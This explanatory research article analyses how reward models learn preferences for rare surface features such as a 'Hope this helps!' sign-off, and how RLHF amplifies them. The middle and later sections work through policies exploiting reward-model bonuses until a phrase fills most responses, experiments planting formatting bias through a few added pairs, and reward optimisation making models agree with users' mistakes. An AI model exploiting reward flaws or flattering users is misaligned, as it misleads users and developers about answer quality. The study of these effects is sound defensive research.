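# Debiasing reward models against features that rarely appear in training data

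## Reward models, surface features and what counts as rare

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers build reward models because nobody can grade every answer a language model produces in training. Instead, people or other language models compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Developers then use its scores in place of new comparisons.

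A comparison shows which answer was preferred, but not why. If the winning answers also tend to be longer, have more bullet points, or end with a friendly phrase, training can produce a reward model that gives extra points for those features. Debiasing means removing such a preference without damaging the rest of what the reward model has learned. Most research on debiasing deals with features that are common throughout the training data. A feature that appears in only a few dozen examples, or in five, is a different and less studied problem.

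Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes in two stages. Developers first collect preference pairs, each made of two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and train the reward model on them. They then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model therefore scores a great deal of text that no judge ever saw. Preference datasets vary a lot in size. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes an open dataset of 80,000 pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one of 26 million. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes millions of human judgments, noisy enough that a reward model can pick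 up labelling artefacts and superficial preferences about style.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair holds no scores, only a winner. The standard bridge from one to the other is a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the reward model's scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns them into a probability:

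P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, and a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

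Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices the judges actually made. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when both responses get the same score, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs.

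The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels out. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point to any response that ends with a certain phrase. If both responses in a pair end with it, the extra point doesn't change the probability, so the pair provides no evidence about whether the point is warranted. All the direct evidence comes from pairs in which only one response ends with the phrase.

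### When a surface feature is spurious

A surface feature is a property of wording or layout that can change while the substance of a response stays the same. It is spurious if it predicts which response the judges chose but does not make a response better. Data can show whether a feature predicts the judges' choices, but it is harder to determine whether the feature makes a response better.

Length is the most familiar surface feature. In three open datasets, Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response won 55.7% of the time for web research questions with human judgments, 59.6% for technical questions where upvotes decided the winner, and 63.1% for machine-generated dialogues. Newer data is similar. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter response won 40.3% of about 155,000 human preference pairs, so the longer one won at most 59.7%.

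Always picking the longer answer is therefore only somewhat better than chance. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained relied on length much more than that would suggest. Among several responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on the web questions, the dataset with the weakest preference for longer answers of the three. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found length bias when they tested five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another*.

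Length is at best partly spurious. Padding is spurious, but an answer may also be longer because it has more content, as Singhal and colleagues point out. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that pushing length down everywhere can remove informative content.

The cleanest way to separate a feature's effect from that of other differences between responses is to compare counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write such pairs for five features and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They also examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of the reward models they were testing. When only one response in a training pair used list-style formatting, judges had preferred it 65.5% of the time.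 For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet the reward models matched human judgment better on lists, the feature more strongly favored in the training data. On the counterfactual pairs, they disagreed with the human majority in only around 15% of cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon.

Tallying wins and losses cannot show that a feature is spurious. Somebody has to compare responses with and without the feature and judge whether it improves them.

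### Difference rate and win share

A feature's difference rate, p, is the share of preference pairs in which exactly one of the two responses has the feature. Its win share, q, is the share of those pairs in which the response with the feature won. A counterexample is one of those pairs in which the response with the favoured feature lost. A set of N pairs therefore contains N·p·q wins for the feature and N·p·(1 − q) counterexamples.

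If the length feature is defined as "is the longer of the two responses", p is close to 1, because two responses seldom have exactly the same length, and q is between 0.56 and 0.63. For lists in the Skywork sample, q is 0.655.

A feature can appear in every response and still have a difference rate, p, of zero. This would happen, for example, if one assistant wrote every response in a dataset and ended each with the same sign-off.

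*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring the traits that preference data encourages, already uses numbers similar to p and q. An AI annotator picks which response in each pair shows a trait more. The trait's relevance is the share of pairs with a clear answer, which is a looser version of p. The toolkit also computes Cohen's kappa, which measures how far the annotator's picks agree with the human choices beyond chance. With chance agreement set at one half, as in the toolkit's implementation, kappa equals 2q − 1. The main measure, strength, is relevance times kappa, or roughly p(2q − 1).

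On general data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, the most encouraged trait was more structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17. Findeis and colleagues multiply by relevance when calculating strength, to bring out traits that matter across a whole dataset. This is sensible for describing a dataset, but a trait with a tiny p scores close to zero whatever its q, so it is better to keep p and q separate when the feature is rare.

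### Two kinds of rarity

In debiasing research, "rare" usually describes an uncommon combination of a feature and a label, rather than a feature that seldom appears. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a much-used example called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, waterbirds mostly onto water and landbirds mostly onto land. An image classifier can do well on most of these pictures from the background alone. Every picture has a background, so the spurious feature is always present, but few pictures pair a bird with the wrong background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Two larger datasets in the same paper also have rare combinations. In a set of celebrity faces where hair colour is correlated with gender, 1,387 of 162,770 pictures show blond men. In a set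 of sentence pairs where words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions, 1,521 of 206,175 pairs contain such a word even though one sentence follows from the other.

Each of these counts covers only the smallest group in its dataset, around 1% of the data. There are other counterexamples, such as the landbirds on water. Even the smallest groups range from dozens of examples to more than a thousand, and a training method can give them more weight.

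When the feature itself is rare, the training data contains few examples of it and few or no counterexamples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) make this distinction explicitly in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, and they measure rarity by the share of training examples that contain the spurious pattern. They cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to all images with pink backgrounds. In their main experiments, they add a small pattern to a few images of a single class, so the training data contains no counterexamples.

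Yang and colleagues also state that the traditional remedies (balancing groups, subsampling, data augmentation) do not apply to rare spurious correlations. They use this claim as motivation but do not test it, and it looks too broad. Balancing needs existing counterexamples, but augmentation does not, at least once someone has noticed the feature and can write new examples involving it. How far the claim holds for preference pairs depends on the remedy and on whether the data contain a few counterexamples or none.

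Most features that look scarce in preference data are not rare in this second sense. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counted format features in four preference datasets and found links in roughly 1 to 3% of responses. The largest dataset has 700,000 pairs, and its preferred responses alone contain about 15,000 links.

### An invented example

Small numbers are easier to follow in a fixed case. The following one is invented.

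A developer trains a reward model on 80,000 preference pairs. In 40 of them, exactly one response ends with "Hope this helps!", so p = 40/80,000 = 0.0005. The phrase does not improve the quality of an answer, but the response with it won in 30 of the 40 pairs, so q = 0.75. It lost in the other 10, which are counterexamples. No pair has the phrase in both responses, so it appears in 40 of the 160,000 responses, or 1 in 4,000.

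In a harsher variant, only 5 pairs have the phrase in exactly one response, and that response wins in all 5, so there are no counterexamples. Here p = 0.0000625 and q = 1, and one response in 32,000 has the phrase.

| | Main example | Harsher variant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Pairs where exactly one response has the phrase | 40 | 5 |
| Difference rate p | 0.0005 | 0.0000625 |
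| Pairs the phrase won | 30 | 5 |
| Win share q | 0.75 | 1 |
| Counterexamples | 10 | 0 |
| Responses with the phrase | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

A worthless phrase may win often because it came mostly from a model that wrote better answers anyway, or it may win by luck. The odds of such a phrase winning all five of its pairs by chance are 1 in 32, so if a thousand worthless phrases each appeared in five pairs, about thirty of them would win every time. The odds of winning 30 or more pairs out of 40 by chance are much lower, at about 1 in 900, but a dataset of this size contains so many phrases that some could still do it.

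The counts are made up, but the dataset size matches the open Skywork set, and the phrase comes from a real case. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested a leading open reward model on Python debugging questions and found that it gave significantly higher scores to answers ending with exactly "Hope this helps!". The phrase appeared in 0.0% of the ordinary responses they sampled for those questions. The language model they used as a judge did not significantly disfavor the phrase, which is consistent with the phrase being merely empty. They did not trace the preference back to training pairs, so the 40 pairs are not a finding about that model.

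A sign-off that appears in one of 4,000 responses is harmless in the training data, but the policy trains against the reward model's scores and can use the phrase far more often than it appears there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a habit of mentioning goblins grew over several model releases after one reward signal gave higher scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

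### Four families of remedy

Reweighting makes some preference pairs count more in the loss and others less or not at all. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses it to reduce length and formatting biases. Counterfactual augmentation adds training pairs whose two responses differ only in the feature, with labels that give the feature no credit or count against it. An adversarial head is a classifier trained to detect the feature from the reward model's internal state, while the developer trains the reward model to make that detection fail. Product-of-experts training pairs the reward model with a bias expert, a deliberately limited second model that predicts the preferred response from the spurious feature alone, so learning the feature does less to lower the reward model's training loss.

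## How a few pairs can teach a strong preference

In the invented example, only 40 of 80,000 preference pairs have the phrase "Hope this helps!" in one response but not the other. The reward model can still learn a strong preference for the phrase, because the weight that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss depends on how often the response with the phrase wins in those pairs, not on how many of them there are.

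### The weight of a lone phrase

Take a reward model with a single adjustable number, w. It gives w points to a response that ends with the phrase and 0 points to any other response. Pairs in which both responses end with the phrase, or neither does, have a loss of ln 2 whatever w is. In the others, the model predicts that the response with the phrase wins with probability σ(w). With difference rate p and win share q, the average loss is

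L(w) = −p·[q·ln σ(w) + (1 − q)·ln σ(−w)] + (1 − p)·ln 2

and its slope is

dL/dw = −p·(q − σ(w))

At the minimum the slope is zero. Since p multiplies the whole expression, it drops out, which leaves σ(w) = q, or

w = ln(q / (1 − q))

So the best weight makes the predicted chance of a win equal the share of wins in the data. The other 79,960 pairs can't pull w toward zero, because their loss is the same for every w. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. For a single yes-or-no variable, logistic regression always gives this weight, which is the logarithm of the odds.

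The phrase won 30 of its 40 pairs, so its weight is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A feature that differs in every pair and wins 60% of the time, roughly as often as the longer response does in human preference data, has a weight of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The phrase's weight is more than two and a half times that of the common feature, even though the phrase appears in only one response in 4,000.

Rarity does make the estimate of w less precise. The standard error is 1/√(N·p·q·(1 − q)), or about 0.37 for the phrase and 0.007 for the common feature. A 95% interval for the phrase's weight runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. A worthless phrase with an even chance of winning each of 40 pairs has roughly a one in seven chance of winning at least 24, which is enough to give it a weight of 0.41 or more.

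In the harsher variant, the phrase won all 5 of its pairs, so q = 1 and the slope is negative for every w. Increasing w therefore always lowers the loss, and there is no finite optimum. If the phrase had lost a sixth pair, the optimum would be finite, at w = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

### Why a model learns rare features late

The difference rate comes back in once training stops short of the minimum. Gradient descent moves w in small steps down the slope of the loss. In the limit of very small steps, w follows

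dw/dt = p·(q − σ(w))

where t measures the amount of training. Starting from w = 0, the phrase gains weight at a rate of 0.0005 × 0.25 = 0.000125, while the common feature gains it at a rate of 0.1, or 800 times as fast. The phrase needs about 2,200 times as much training to get halfway to its optimum.

For the five-pair variant, the equation has the solution w + e^w = 1 + p·t, so w eventually grows with the logarithm of training time. Although the optimal weight is infinite, the final weight depends on when the developer stops training and need not be large. When the 40-pair phrase is halfway to its optimum, at a weight of 0.55, the five-pair phrase has reached only 0.19.

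Weight decay also depends on p. Developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)·w² to the loss to keep weights small, and the minimum then moves to the point where

p·(q − σ(w)) = λ·w

Dividing both sides by p shows that a feature with difference rate p faces an effective penalty of λ/p. For the phrase, that is 2,000 times the penalty on a feature that differs in every pair. Solving the equation for two values of λ gives these weights:

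| | Common feature (p = 1, q = 0.6) | Phrase in 40 pairs (q = 0.75) | Phrase in 5 pairs (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 0.41 | 1.10 | infinite |
| λ = 0.0001 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

A penalty that barely affects the common feature nearly removes the rare ones, but it would just as strongly shrink a rare feature that improves responses. The table also assumes that every feature enters the model with the same strength, whereas a neural network may encode one feature as a large change in its internal state and another as a small one. If the phrase changes that state by *a* units instead of 1, its effect on the score grows *a*² times as fast, and decay acts on it as if λ were *a*² times smaller. A feature encoded about 45 times as strongly would make up for a difference rate of 1 in 2,000.

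For common features, the order of learning reverses. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyze classifiers in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the training examples. They prove that the network learns the spurious feature first if that feature's strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the real feature. When they trained a classifier on the Waterbirds pictures, the background's influence settled long before the bird's. A search for shortcuts among the features a model learns first will therefore tend to find common ones and miss rare ones.

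### What the rest of the model leaves unexplained

Real reward models respond to many features at once. Suppose that in pair i the other features put the response with the phrase ahead by dᵢ points. Without decay, the best w makes the predicted number of wins, the sum of σ(w + dᵢ) over the 40 pairs, equal the 30 actual wins. The phrase therefore gets credit only for wins that the other features don't explain. If they already predict 30 wins, because those answers were better in ways the model can detect, w is zero.

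*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version of this. It analyzes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's loss has the same logistic form as a reward model's, and for the simple policies the paper studies, DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. The same algebra therefore applies to a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features.

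They split the features into causal ones, which make a response better, and spurious ones. With one of each, write c for the winner's value of the causal feature minus the loser's, and s for the same difference in the spurious feature. Write E[·] for an average over all pairs. Moya and colleagues assume that score gaps stay small, so that a straight line can stand in for σ. The best weights then satisfy two equations:

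E[c²]·w_c + E[cs]·w_s = 2·E[c]

E[cs]·w_c + E[s²]·w_s = 2·E[s]

Solving them for the spurious weight gives

w_s = 2·(E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c]) / (E[c²]·E[s²] − E[cs]²)

Their Theorem 4.1 states that w_s is generically nonzero if either E[s] or E[cs] is nonzero. They call the first case mean spurious bias, meaning that winners have the feature more often than losers do. The second is correlation leakage, in which the spurious feature is correlated with the causal one.

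Moya and colleagues don't discuss rare features, but the formula covers them. For a phrase with difference rate p and win share q, E[s] = p·(2q − 1) and E[s²] = p. Let k be the average causal advantage of the response with the phrase, among pairs where only one has it. Then E[cs] = p·k, and

w_s = 2·(E[c²]·(2q − 1) − k·E[c]) / (E[c²] − p·k²)

The difference rate cancels from both channels except in one term of the denominator, which approaches zero as p gets small. With k = 0, the formula gives the phrase a weight of 1.0, close to the exact value of 1.10. For the five-pair variant, it gives 2 instead of infinity because the assumption of small score gaps fails in that case.

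For a rare feature the formula simplifies to w_s ≈ 2·(2q − 1) − k·w_c, which makes leakage easier to follow. Suppose the phrase won exactly 20 of its 40 pairs, but the answers ending with it were mostly short, and the reward model's preference for length puts them 1 point behind on average. (Length takes the place of the causal feature here; the algebra is the same.) The model would then predict about 11 wins, and a bonus of about 1 point for the phrase raises that to the actual 20. A reward model can thus favor a phrase that wins only half its pairs. A phrase that accompanies *better* answers and still wins only half the time gets a penalty, which is the opposite of what the word "leakage" suggests.

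The word "generically" also covers an exception. If judges respond only to the causal feature and the model measures that feature perfectly, answers containing the phrase win exactly as often as their quality predicts, so the two terms cancel and w_s is zero. The theorem applies when judges respond to the phrase itself or when the model's measure of quality is incomplete. An actual reward model's measure is probably always incomplete to some degree.

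More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Moya and colleagues divide the loss in performance after deployment into a part that shrinks as the training set grows and a part that remains because it comes from the training distribution itself (their Theorem 5.3). Ten times as many pairs from the same source would give the phrase about 300 wins in 400 pairs. The standard error of its weight would fall from 0.37 to 0.12, but the weight would still be 1.10. More data therefore corrects weights that arose by chance, but not those that reflect a real tilt in the data. In Moya and colleagues' tests on small neural networks, accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for standard Bradley-Terry reward models on pick-and-place tasks, where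 increasing preference queries from 200 to 2,000 brought only marginal gains.

Moya and colleagues also propose training on pairs of equally good responses as a remedy. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) follows up by studying how individual pairs of this kind change a model's reliance on spurious features.

Neither derivation accounts for the way a neural network shares its internal features. A real reward model's representation of "Hope this helps!" presumably overlaps with those of other friendly closings, offers of further help and polite tone, so pairs that never contain the phrase can still raise or lower its score. This could be how a reward model comes to favor a phrase that hardly occurs in its training data. The overlap could also lower the phrase's score, if the model has learned from many pairs that empty closings have no value.

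*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that a network can keep relying on a spurious feature even after it has confidently learned the real one. In its experiments on artificial yes-or-no features, the weights on the spurious feature settled at significant values when the spurious correlation was strong.

### Three images in fifty thousand

The original experiments on rare spurious features used image classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained on three datasets: 60,000 images of handwritten digits, 60,000 images of clothing, and 50,000 small color photographs. They picked a target class, such as the digit zero, and added a fixed pattern to between 1 and several thousand of its images. Some patterns were small shapes in a corner, and others were random noise across the whole picture. There were no counterexamples, as in the harsher variant of the example.

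They measured the effect with a "spurious score", the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the network's predicted probability of the target class by more than a tenth. With the strongest noise pattern, going from zero to three altered training images raised the score significantly in all three datasets and for both target classes they tried, and in some cases a single altered image was enough.

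A probability can rise by a tenth without changing the predicted class. Accuracy on test images with the pattern began to drop further at around 10 to 100 altered training images, while accuracy on ordinary test images hardly moved. Patterns that changed the image more tended to have higher average spurious scores (a correlation of 0.84 to 0.98 across the seven patterns), which fits the role of feature strength in the equations above. The convolutional networks trained on the color photographs hardly learned one of the small corner patterns from a few examples, although simpler networks did learn it from the digits and clothing.

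Artificial patterns might be unusually easy to learn, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test with natural ones. They used about 56,000 photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, water or autumn. They removed every training picture with a given context, put back a few that all showed one type of object, and fine-tuned a pretrained network. Then they counted how often the network mistook other objects in that context for the chosen one. Putting back ten pictures had a significant effect in five of nine trials, well above what chance would produce.

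Yang and colleagues' theory is a simplified model, linear regression with a squared loss, and they say explicitly that they don't claim it generalizes to neural networks. Let γ be the share of examples in the target class that have the pattern. The pattern has no effect on the prediction at γ = 0, but its effect rises steeply as γ increases from zero. The rise is continuous, although Yang and colleagues call it a phase transition. It is steepest when the pattern is strong compared with the random variation along the same direction in the data. An exact phrase such as "Hope this helps!" tends to produce a steeper rise than a vague trait such as warmth, because the phrase is the same string every time and warmth varies much more between responses.

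In the formula for the slope, the variance of that random variation and the weight-decay parameter λ appear as a sum in the denominator, so increasing either one should weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues tested both on neural networks, along with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each training step:

| Method | Result in neural networks |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Lower spurious score and better accuracy on images with the pattern, at little cost to ordinary accuracy when well tuned |
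| Random noise added to the inputs | Same as weight decay |
| Gradient clipping | No improvement without a loss of accuracy |

None of the three completely prevented the network from learning the pattern. Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, made networks slightly more susceptible than plain gradient descent did. This would be expected if networks are slow to start learning rare features partly because the gradients are small. The effect was harder to remove after training, and two methods meant to make a trained network forget the altered images barely changed the spurious score.

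These results show that a handful of examples can be enough, but not that a handful is usually enough for a reward model. The networks in the main experiments made 70 passes over their training data, which gave them plenty of time to learn a feature that is learned slowly, but fine-tuning on preference pairs often takes a single pass.

### Hard examples carry most of the effect

The same number of examples can have very different effects, probably because the force each pair exerts on w depends on how the rest of the model scores it. In the equations, a pair in which the phrase wins pushes w upward with a force of 1 − σ(w + dᵢ). At w = 0, this force is 0.02 if the rest of the model already puts the winner 4 points ahead, and 0.88, almost 50 times as much, if it puts the winner 2 points behind.

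*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) found that how strongly an image classifier relies on a spurious feature can depend on which training images contain it. Mulchandani and Kim ranked images by difficulty, measured as a network's error on them early in training. They then drew a line through the center of 100 images of one class, which was 0.2% of the training set. When they altered the 100 easiest images, the trained network misclassified almost none of the images from another class that had the line. When they altered the 100 hardest, it misclassified nearly all of them. The effect grew faster than linearly as the altered images got harder.

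On the easy images, the network also learned to rely on the line within the first few passes over the data, then later stopped. The lone-feature equation cannot produce this reversal, because w only moves toward its optimum. Including the rest of the model makes it possible, at least with weight decay. As the network gets better at recognizing the objects, less error is left for the line to reduce, and decay can shrink the line's weight.

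A second experiment worked in the other direction, starting from an existing correlation. Mulchandani and Kim trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. In the training data, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, and the classifier did badly on women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the pictures of men with glasses, about 1% of the whole training set, greatly improved its accuracy on those women. Removing the easiest 97% did not help.

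For preference data, this suggests that how strongly the reward model comes to prefer the phrase depends on which 40 pairs contain it, as well as on their number. Pairs where one answer is clearly right and the other clearly wrong should add little to the preference. Close calls and pairs where the judge made a mistake should add much more, because other features do a poor job of predicting the judge's choice in those pairs. None of the experiments described here tested this in reward models, but preference data does contain many close calls and mistakes.

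### Evidence from language models

Tests on language models have mostly used features that are far from rare. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) come closest to varying the difference rate directly in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted spurious features in either 10% or 90% of the training data and fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes. In one math dataset, the correct solutions in the affected pairs always contained "the", "number" or "in". They compared DPO with KTO, a related preference method, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the good answers.

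Going from 10% to 90% made little difference to DPO in most tasks. Its accuracy went from 77.5% to 78.1% on the math problems with the planted words, and from 31.1% to 30.2% on document questions whose correct answers always contained a date. The biggest drop came in another dataset of document questions, where every affected "correct" answer was "no answer". Supervised fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8% on that dataset, while DPO fell only from 30.9% to 28.4%.

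The flat DPO results are equally compatible with p not mattering and with the models having ignored the planted features at both levels. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct, and a model can learn to favor dates without getting more questions wrong. Also, 10% of an 80,000-pair dataset is 8,000 pairs, two hundred times as many as in the invented example. None of the studies discussed here ran a direct test, which would hold the win share fixed, lower the difference rate from 10% to 0.01%, and compare a reward model's scores on counterfactual pairs.

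Shuieh and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass, with a learning rate of 0.000003 and a weight decay of 0.01. In the usual implementation, weight decay at these settings shrinks the weights by at most three parts in a hundred million per step. Weight decay this weak gives almost no protection against rare features, so any protection in such a run has to come from its short duration.

Moya and colleagues' language-model experiment also used common features. They fine-tuned a model with DPO to choose between hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as building age or lobby size correlated with real advantages such as price and rating. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, but accuracy fell to 74% when they removed the correlation and to 64% when they reversed it. This shows that preference training can make a language model rely on spurious features, but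 it doesn't test rare ones, since every hotel has a building age.

Some evidence suggests that lopsided win shares can come from how the preference data is generated. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares DPO on data from a single pair of models with DPO on data from a larger pool of models and an external judge. In its theoretical analysis, spurious features are more likely to emerge when the data comes from few pairs of models. In its experiments, the two settings differed by about 27% in reward accuracy, the rate at which the policy being trained ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, which suggests that the single-pair data contained systematic signals besides quality. With a fixed pair of models, every verbal habit peculiar to the stronger one gets a high win share, however rarely it appears.

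## How optimisation makes a rare feature common

A bonus of 1.10 points for "Hope this helps!" affects the reward model's predictions in only 40 of 80,000 training pairs. But a policy trained on the scores writes its own responses and can add the phrase to any of them. How common the phrase becomes depends on how often the policy initially wrote it and how hard the developer optimizes against the scores. Suppose the policy initially uses the phrase in 1 of every 4,000 responses, the same rate as in the training data.

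### Picking the best of 256 responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of 256 responses contains the phrase is

1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^256 ≈ 0.062

The selected response can only contain the phrase if at least one candidate does, so at most 6.2% of selected responses can contain it. The share would reach 6.2% only if the bonus always outweighed every other difference between responses, and a bonus of 1.10 points usually doesn't. If the rest of the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 0.34% of selected responses contain the phrase, or 1 in 300.

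*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for best-of-n selection. Each response's starting probability is multiplied by n·U^(n−1), where U is the share of responses that score no higher. Since U is never more than 1, best-of-n can make a feature at most n times as common. The phrase is so rare that getting it into 94% of responses would take at least 11,000 samples per prompt.

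### Training the policy on the scores

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. The usual objective is

average score − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of moving them. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

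(starting probability) · exp(score / β)

Now split the score into a bonus w for the phrase and a remainder that has nothing to do with it. Adding up the probabilities of all responses with the phrase, and of all responses without it, makes the remainder cancel. What is left is

new odds of the phrase = old odds · exp(w/β)

The phrase's weight is ln 3, because it won 30 of its 40 pairs. With β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds that a response contains the phrase by exp(10 · ln 3) = 3^10 = 59,049. The old odds were 1 to 3,999, so the new odds are about 14.8 to 1, and the phrase appears in about 94% of responses.

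The judges favored the phrase by 3 to 1. With a penalty strength of β = 1, training would multiply the phrase's odds by 3, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of no penalty. If 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the policy with the highest average score gives the first answer every time. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that score individual steps of reasoning. The policy depends exponentially on those scores, so it is highly sensitive to a score that is too high.

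The penalty doesn't protect against such a rare feature because making a feature with starting frequency f nearly universal incurs a penalty of only about β·ln(1/f) points per response. For the phrase, that is 0.83 points, less than the 1.10 it adds to the reward. For a phrase ten times rarer, the penalty would be 0.23 points higher, and the phrase would still appear in about 60% of responses.

The result is much more sensitive to w and β:

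| β | Odds multiplier at w = 1.10 | Final share at w = 1.10 | Final share at w = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| 0.2 | 243 | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% | 95% |

The last column uses the weight that remained after mild weight decay in the reward model. At β = 0.1, halving the weight means that the phrase ends a few responses instead of most of them. The statistical uncertainty in w matters just as much. Its 95% interval, from 0.4 to 1.8, corresponds to final shares from about 1% to more than 99.9%, so forty pairs give very little information about what the policy will do.

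Both calculations assume that the phrase is independent of the rest of the reward. If adding the phrase lowered the rest of the score by 0.3 points, say by making a terse answer sound padded, the final share at β = 0.1 would fall from 94% to about 42%. If the phrase tended to appear in answers that scored well anyway, the share would be higher. The second calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not do. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

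Shapira and colleagues point out that the change in a behavior's frequency is proportional to f(1 − f), and conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy almost never or almost always shows the behavior. This holds for weak optimization. In the example, however, f(1 − f) is 0.00025, but the exponential term is large enough to outweigh it.

### From biased pairs to a biased policy

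Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for certain formatting and followed it through both stages. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which both responses had the same text but only the chosen one had the format. They trained each reward model for one pass through the data and tested it on 200 pairs whose responses differed only in the format.

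| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers the bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

One pass over 100 pairs was enough to give a reward model a clear preference for lists. These pairs had an unusually strong effect because only the format could explain the choice. Forty natural pairs, whose responses differ in many ways, would probably have a weaker effect.

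Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies. With DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policies used more bold text and lists than the model they started from, even when the reward model had seen no planted pairs. Methods that kept scoring fresh responses from the changing policy amplified the formats more. One round of such training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO on 60,000. The experiment supports the claim that a few planted pairs can change a policy, but it doesn't show that training can make a format common when it starts in only 1 response in 4,000, because the starting models already used both formats.

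Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores predict if optimisation will make a model agree with users' mistakes more or less often. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each question, had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

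### The goblins

The best-documented case of a small verbal habit growing through training comes from OpenAI. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the investigation include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

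The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful mentor who would undercut pretension through language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which makes the word about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

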